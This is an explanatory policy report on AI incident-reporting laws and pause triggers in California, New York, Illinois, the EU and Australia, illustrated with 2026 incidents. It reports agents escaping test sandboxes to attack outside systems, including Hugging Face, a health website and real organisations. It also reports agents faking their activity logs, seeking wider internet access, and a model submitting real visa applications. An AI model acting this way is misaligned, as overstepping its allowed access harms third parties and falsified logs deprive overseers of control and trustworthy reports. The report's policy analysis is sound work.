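# Private and public standards for AI incident disclosure and pause triggers

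## What disclosure standards and pause triggers are, and who sets them

A disclosure standard specifies which events an AI developer must report, to whom, and how fast. A pause trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires a developer to stop training, using internally or releasing a model. Both apply mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. So far, the companies that build these models have written most of the pause triggers, in their own policy documents. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois, along with the European Union, have written most of the disclosure standards. Whether this division should last became a political issue in 2026, after AI agents began breaking into other people's systems during testing.

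### One event under two sets of rules

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training an agent (a model that acts through software tools) on a search task in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to have no connection to the live internet. The agent found a way to send questions to a public chatbot outside the sandbox. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and confusion followed about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert.

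OpenAI then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems again to look for other gaps. This was the company's second pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The first followed the July breach in which OpenAI agents left their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

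Federal law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose the event. A CNA explainer published four days earlier found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some general rules might apply in particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. Neither kind of rule obviously covers an agent that asked a chatbot about twenty questions.

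California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is more directly relevant. It requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives the threshold as deaths, injuries or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state thought even the Hugging Face breach fell short of this threshold. If an attack on another company's servers did not qualify, the September episode is unlikely to. This is an inference from the July case, not a ruling on the later one, but it suggests that OpenAI stopped work on its best models over an event that American law did not require it to disclose.

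### Incidents, near misses, thresholds and triggers

People use "incident" loosely for any event in which an AI system causes harm or misbehaves. A reportable incident is an event that a law requires a developer to report to an authority within a set time. A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but foreseeably could have. A control incident is an event in which an AI agent crosses the limits its operator set, without being instructed to.

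The September event was clearly a control incident. Whether it was also a near miss is a matter of judgement that depends mostly on how one reads "foreseeably" in the definition, and a company and a regulator could easily read it differently. One of the agent's questions, about the capital of France, was harmless. But four of the eighteen questions it sent once it knew the route worked asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

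A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires stated safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. For example, a threshold might be the ability to help build a biological weapon or to break into well-defended networks unaided. Companies publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. A threshold that requires only extra safeguards is not a pause trigger, because work can continue once the safeguards are in place. A pause trigger can also be an event, such as a failed safeguard or a model's escape, rather than a capability level.

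Not every pause comes from a trigger. The automatic stop that should have ended the September run appears to have been a trigger, but it did not work. By OpenAI's own account, it decided on the wider halt afterwards. A discretionary pause like that is less useful for predicting what a company will do next time, because it shows only what management thought best at the time and provides no written condition to check against events.

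### What a model can do and what has happened

Capability triggers and incident reports rest on different kinds of evidence, and either kind can exist without the other. Triggers are based on test results, ideally gathered before anything has gone wrong, while incident reports are based on logs and damage after something has.

Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern because of its capabilities, not a harmful incident, so a duty to report such incidents would not have applied. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington of nine frontier AI frameworks, says Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. This ability led the White House to briefly consider reviewing such models before release, but the order it issued in June made the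 arrangement voluntary.

The September event, by contrast, disproved part of OpenAI's safety case, the written argument for why the training was safe to run. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which turned out to be wrong, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could have reached the internet without crossing any threshold for weapons knowledge or hacking skill, so a framework built only on such thresholds could have let the run continue.

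Tests miss abilities that the testers failed to draw out, while incident reports arrive late, and only if somebody noticed the incident. The two can still correct each other, because a run of control incidents in models that had passed every test is good evidence that the tests or the thresholds are wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, similarly describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence about risk for later policy to use.

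Companies can disclose incidents to government officials or to the public. California's SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts them from the public records law, so a mandatory report may inform only officials. OpenAI's account of September 20 was public from the start, but a company that publishes voluntarily also chooses what to publish. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that agents had hijacked a German website and kept it quiet.

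### Five choices in any standard

For every disclosure standard or pause trigger, someone has to have the power to write it, take the measurements, decide whether it has been met, determine what happens then, and change it. A company or a public authority can hold each of these powers, or they can share it, and the same party need not hold all five.

Some standards combine public and private writing. SB 53 is a public statute, but much of what it makes binding is private text, since it requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its own framework, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The EU Code of Practice is also mixed. It is a voluntary document, drawn up with outside experts chairing the working groups, and it supplies the detail for four broadly worded duties in the EU's AI Act. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*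 (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with third parties to verify it. They wanted a private standard because they expected AI to move faster than government, but they said it was no replacement for legislation.

By default, companies evaluate their own models. SB 53 requires a developer only to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, while Illinois requires third-party evaluation. The EU Code also requires it, except when a model is similar to another already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find qualified experts. An outside evaluator may not be independent if the company picks and pays it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure"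 to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's advisers have suggested that officials could assign the evaluations instead.

Someone still has to decide what to do after a measurement. In September, an alert fired and a person acknowledged it, but the run continued for hours. Reporting rules set by government can also leave the company to judge whether it must report an incident. Under the federal securities rule, the company determines whether an incident is material, and a pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would let the developer decide whether and how to report at all.

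The consequence may be a report, a fine, an added safeguard or a halt. California can enforce a developer's own rules, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they write and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that compulsory shutdown provisions had lost support and that none of the newer state bills contained one. But in November, California's government proposed letting officials stop a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before a court had reviewed it, and the proposal binds no one until the legislature acts.

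The power to change a standard deserves more attention than it gets. After September 20, OpenAI added new network controls without asking anyone. Such speed is the usual argument for private rules, but a company can weaken its rules just as quickly. Public rules vary in how easily they can be changed. The European AI Office can designate a model as subject to the AI Act's strictest duties even if it was trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold. Under an abandoned clause of SB 53, the attorney general would have reported to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers and then had to wait for a new statute.

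The table applies the five choices to OpenAI's September pause, to the two halves of SB 53, and to what California proposed in November.

| | OpenAI's pause | SB 53: safety frameworks | SB 53: incident reports | California's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | OpenAI | The developer, under a legal duty to have one | The legislature | The state |
| Who measures | OpenAI | The developer; outside evaluators optional | The developer | Licensed independent organisations |
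| Who decides | OpenAI | The developer first, the attorney general in enforcement | The developer first, then the state | State officials, with court review |
| What follows | A halt until OpenAI is satisfied | Civil penalties for a breach | A confidential report | An emergency shutdown order |
| Who can change it | OpenAI | The developer | The legislature | The state |

Most of the law now in force thus falls between purely private and purely public standards. Under the California arrangement, which Ziosi calls "trust but verify", companies design the risk practices because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release for the November proposals, instead recommends that the state, not companies, set baseline standards. Even so,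 independent organisations would turn those standards into test procedures, and developers would write the protocols for shutting down their own models.

### From company frameworks to statutes, 2023 to 2026

The private standards came first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI also argued that year for government licensing of powerful models. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024. Their signatories, 20 by CSIS's count, voluntarily promised to write and publish safety frameworks, and to assess and reduce the risks those frameworks describe.

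California's legislature took a much stricter approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down, and clearer liability for harm. Several of the largest developers opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A compromise bill, SB 53, passed a year later and took effect on January 1, 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) gives the same date for the state's new requirements on AI developers. The EU Code of Practice dates from 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, to take effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require third-party safety audits.

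According to CSIS, the most demanding bills failed, and the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. It says these laws resemble company practice because the same firms, academics and civil society groups took part in every round of drafting. That seems right for the period it covers, so the early statutes are weak evidence of what legislatures would have chosen on their own.

By late August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 9 it called for mandatory national rules that would include incident reporting. On September 18, two days before the agent in OpenAI's sandbox began questioning its chatbot, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".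 The agencies' November report recommends wider reporting and shortening the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. California's legislators can introduce bills on the recommendations from December 7.

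## What the law counts as a reportable AI incident

California's November proposals would widen a very narrow reporting duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds of event that qualify. Two require a death or an injury, one requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and only one requires no harm. New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word. The European Union uses another definition, and the definitions differ most clearly when someone steals a copy of a model and nobody is injured.

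### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The first incidents that SB 53 lists involve model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, usually without the developer's safeguards. The developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, tampering with them, or exfiltration (moving them out of the developer's systems), but only if death or bodily injury results.

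The clause on loss of control has the same condition. A developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it if the model injures even one person, but this clause does not apply if the model only wipes a company's billing records. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, also lists loss of property here, but the enacted text does not mention it. The statute does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an agent that has ignored its instructions but that its developer can still switch off.

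Another kind of incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

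- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A purely financial disaster can therefore qualify if it is big enough. Property includes intangible property, which presumably covers data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. The statute does not specify how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". The natural reading is that the harm itself must pass the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, but an official who wanted earlier reports could argue that a smaller harm on the way to a catastrophe is enough. The state's reported view that the Hugging Face breach fell short of the threshold fits the first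 reading better.

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". It may not cover a model that exploits an unprotected gap in those controls, because that model has not obviously deceived anyone. It does not cover a model that deceives an outside company but not its developer. Someone must also judge that the deception indicates danger on the 50-person or $1 billion scale, and the first person to do so will work for the company that built the model.

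The deception clause also has an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Safety testers deliberately build situations that could lead a model to lie or disable its monitoring, to find out whether it will. Without an exception, laboratories that ran more of these tests could have to file more reports, which would give them a reason to test less.

However, the exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. A model that fooled the developer's monitoring during a hacking test or ordinary training could still trigger a report. This matters because some of the incidents of 2026 began inside cybersecurity tests. Tests with several purposes will be harder to classify, and the developer's own description of the test will probably be the main evidence of what it was for.

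The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers has a second, slightly wider definition of "critical safety incident". Under it, unauthorised access to weights counts if it causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. But this definition only helps to identify which employees are protected, namely those whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, and does not expand what the company must report. The California Legislature left the property wording out of the reporting rules, whether by choice or by oversight.

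### What a California developer files, and when

SB 53 requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. But the law's penalty for failing to report applies only to *large* frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

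The company must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the plain wording, the 24-hour deadline applies only to a *critical safety incident*, so it doesn't cover dangers that fall outside that definition, even imminent ones.

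The report can be brief. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event was associated with internal use of the model. The developer need not explain the cause or describe what it has since fixed. It may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Officials can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

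The public gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, first due on January 1, 2027. There are so few frontier developers, and the definition of a reportable incident is so narrow, that the first report could easily contain no incidents. An empty report would be weak evidence of how often models misbehave.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, large developers also have to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries give the state some information even when there is no incident, but they rely on the company's own assessment and stay confidential.

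### What New York and Illinois changed

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same four kinds of incident, the same exception for evaluations and the same definition of catastrophic risk. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since developers of the most advanced models operate in all of them. That seems right for the definition, but the other provisions differ more.

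The main change is the deadline. In New York, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also gives 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which makes it easier for a company to say that it was still investigating. This difference in wording may not matter much when someone has died, but it matters more for deception, because the evidence may sit in logs for weeks before anyone is certain what the model was doing.

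The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, so a developer that operates nationwide will soon have to meet a three-day deadline whatever California does. Both laws keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, they go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and require annual summaries, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

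An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, has the same $1 million and $3 million maximums (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

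The states also differ in how easily the rules can change. New York's office can write its own regulations and may consider further reporting requirements, including what a developer should disclose after an incident. It is less certain whether the office could use that power to cover events outside the statutory definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the SB 53 definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but this duty does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois, by contrast, require the annual report to include any recommended changes to the law.

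### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and requires reports to national authorities. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models, and requires reports to the European AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting covers only Article 73, so a developer of frontier models should not rely on it.

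The Article 55 duty is already in force. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, including powers to demand information and recall models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

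Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

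The definition in Article 3(49) is broader than the American one in most respects. It covers a single case of serious illness, harm that an AI system caused only indirectly, and serious property damage well below $1 billion. It is narrower in one respect, because it does not cover a model that fools its developer's monitoring but harms nobody, which could be a critical safety incident in California.

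Article 55 requires the provider to track and document serious incidents, and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". It sets no specific deadline, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice does, depending on the kind of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

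A company that has signed the Code must report an incident even if its model is only "reasonably suspected" of having caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, 2025). It has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, an assurance that SB 53 does not contain. However, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests it may be too early to know whether this assurance will hold in practice.

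The table sets out the reporting rules in four places. The fines in the first three columns are for failing to report, and the European fine is for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | Illinois: SB 315 (from 2027) | EU: Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state; universities' academic research exempt | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
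| What triggers a report | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | The same as California | The same as California | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident poses imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm |
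| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Anonymised annual summary from 2029 | Nothing automatically; confidentiality rules apply |
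| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### A stolen model, and nobody hurt

Suppose in the spring of 2027 an intruder copies the weights of a company's best model from its servers. The company's security staff find the evidence three days later. The company is large, sells in all three states and in Europe, and has signed the Code of Practice. Nobody has been injured, and nobody knows who has the weights.

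Under California law, the theft counts as unauthorised access and exfiltration, which meets part of the clause on weights. But that clause also requires death or injury, and the theft has caused neither. No loss of control has injured anyone, and the model has not deceived anyone.

The remaining category, catastrophic harm, probably does not cover the theft, even if the weights are intangible property worth more than $1 billion. The damage has to come from something the model does, such as a cyberattack, and here a person copied a file. A fall in the company's own value does not count either. So the company has no duty to report the theft under SB 53.

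The answer is the same in New York and Illinois. Their 72-hour deadline makes no difference, because it never starts.

In the EU, this company has five days to report. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model is reportable in its own right, and this specifically includes the exfiltration of weights. The company must therefore report whether or not the thief has used the model.

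A company that had not signed the Code would have a better case for staying silent in Europe too. It would owe only the duty in Article 55, which depends on the definition in Article 3(49), and that definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The company could argue that no AI system malfunctioned and that nobody suffered serious harm. The AI Office could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. It is hard to predict which of them would win. In Europe, only the Code, which is voluntary, gives a firm answer on this point.

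If the model had instead copied its own weights to an outside server during ordinary training, by feeding false information to the company's monitoring system, the three American laws could require a report even though nobody was hurt. The model would have deceived its developer, and a report would be required if the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The answer in Europe stays the same, because the Code also covers a model that exfiltrates itself. It is odd that the American duty depends on whether a person or the model took the weights, since a copy in unknown hands is about as dangerous either way.

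American legislators have treated stolen weights as a risk even when no one has been injured. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered theft, unauthorised access and escape of model weights if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It also covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request. A National Law Review summary, which appears to follow the RAISE Act's wording before the amendment, lists theft of weights and failures of technical controls without mentioning injury. The compromise in California introduced the injury condition, and New York adopted it when it aligned its law with California's.

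The narrower rule has advantages. Officials can usually tell whether someone has died, while companies and regulators can argue indefinitely about whether an event "increased the risk" of something. A broader rule could also overwhelm a small state office with reports of minor intrusions. But the theft of model weights is a serious, rare and clearly defined event, and a warning would be most useful before the thief does anything with the model.

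Waiting for an injury is also a problem when a model is stolen, because the developer has no logs of what someone does with it on their own computers. If an attack follows months later, the developer may never learn that its model was involved, and the 15 days would never begin. For theft, at least, the Code's approach seems clearly better.

### Other American duties, and the federal gap

Several general American laws could still apply to the stolen weights. If the developer is publicly traded, the securities rule would probably apply, since a frontier developer whose main asset is its model would struggle to argue that the theft was immaterial to investors. A privately held developer has no such duty. Because the rule exists to protect shareholders, the disclosure covers the likely effect on the company's finances and operations and need not discuss what a thief might do with the model.

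State laws on data breaches would apply only if the intruder also took the kinds of personal information they protect. CNA adds that some federal statutes require companies in sectors such as health care and finance to report leaks of personal information. Weights are not ordinarily customer records, so a theft of weights alone would probably fall outside all of these laws.

The company's public statements could also break the law. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which CNA suggests could include concealing known security weaknesses. So the company might be within the law if it kept quiet about the theft, but might break it by assuring customers that its weights were secure. These rules punish deception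 after the fact, but don't require the company to notify any official promptly of the theft.

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal reporting system instead of California's if one ever exists. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state will treat it as complying with SB 53's reporting rules to the extent that it meets that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it breaks California law. Federal guidance that the federal government couldn't enforce might therefore become binding on developers that choose to follow it.

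Reports made under the federal standard need not go to California, so the state could end up enforcing a reporting duty without receiving the reports. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy whenever they file with the federal authorities. Illinois has a similar clause, but, according to Morrison Foerster, a federal system qualifies there only if it also requires independent audits.

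There is nothing to designate yet, but Congress has a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", CNA reported in September 2026. A separate Senate proposal would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions, which is closer to an inspection power than a reporting rule.

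The reporting bill would fill the most obvious gap in the state laws, because it would cover what a model does before anyone is hurt. From its description, however, the bill appears to address only the behaviour of models, so it might not cover theft by a person. It could also displace the state laws, depending on how Congress drafts it, since SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

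### Australia's plan

Australia announced on November 10, 2026 that it would legislate a duty to report AI incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan under which frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A new regulator would enforce the duty with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, and companies that failed to comply would face "significant penalties". The government has not published a draft law or decided what counts as an incident, which companies the law will cover, how quickly they must report incidents or how large the penalties will be.

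The best guide to what Australia might count as an incident is a review it released the same day, prompted by OpenAI agents infiltrating a government health website. The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, one of which was to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents", with a deadline. Neither phrase depends on death or injury, so a law that followed the recommendation would cover events that the American definitions leave out. It is uncertain whether such a law would cover the stolen weights, because the thief in that example is a person, not an agent.

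The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use certain voluntarily disclosed information against whoever provided it. In October, a parliamentary committee had advised the prime minister to extend these to frontier AI companies. Such protections could matter a great deal for near misses, because a company can often keep them to itself and has little reason to report them if the report may later become evidence against it. The government accepted the review's recommendation, but its announcement of the new law did not mention the protections.

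## The AI incidents of 2026, near misses and voluntary disclosure

The breach that prompted Australia's review was one of dozens of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. According to Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published that September by the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned about these incidents from AI companies, affected organisations, outside researchers and government testers. None of the incidents became public through mandatory reports. Four of them have timelines detailed enough to compare.

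### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could solve hacking problems when the agents used a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment. Over five days, they broke into several outside computers on the way to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which cited METR's investigation. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

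According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the attack on Hugging Face took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI published its first account on July 21, ten days after the attack began and one day after its discovery.

OpenAI appears quick by these dates, but that depends on what counts as discovery. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, studied only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. So it is still unclear when OpenAI first had reason to suspect an escape. Under New York's law, that date could start the 72-hour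 clock.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting in SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office's reading is fair for the clauses that require death, injury or a catastrophe, since nobody was hurt and nobody has suggested $1 billion in damage.

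It is less convincing for the clause on deception, which requires no harm. Agents that fake their own logs have arguably deceived their developer to subvert its monitoring. The exception for evaluations might not apply, since this was a hacking test. The remaining question would be whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow gave his answer about two weeks before METR published its findings on the logs. The state may well have been right, but it has not addressed the strongest argument against its position.

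State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI, but this does not establish that it was required to. The breach fits the Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly well. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market, and the model involved was an internal research model. A cautious company might notify the AI Office without conceding that it had a duty to do so.

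### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, a prototype OpenAI model in training got past restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics and entered a section containing private files. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a generic inbox that is checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the delay between breach and notice at 84 days.

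Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Some Australian experts wanted a prosecution. But in November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action, Information Age reported.

Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report the breach. Because the loss of control injured nobody, SB 53 would have required a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI. EU rules might have required one. An intrusion into private files might be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, but it is not obvious how the rights definition applies to Australian files on an Australian server.

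### Anthropic's breaches of three organisations

OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions stated that the machines had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

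Claude then gained access to the real systems of three organisations. One model accessed a company's database and several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used software to flag 9.2 million of them for closer reading, and found no other cases as serious.

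Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developer intends), because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been too quick to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

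This revision also matters for the legal question. Nobody died, so only SB 53's deception clause could apply. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, which points against requiring a report. But it also found weak evidence that one model's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not match its internal state, and that the same model's reasoning would have fooled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems. An official would have had to rely on Anthropic for all of this information, and the July account alone would have made the case look easier to decide than it was.

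State data breach laws might also apply, but they generally require the organisation holding the data to notify the people affected. In this case, that organisation did not know about the breach until Anthropic told it, so its ability to comply depended on Anthropic's voluntary disclosure.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another test, in which a Claude model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them.

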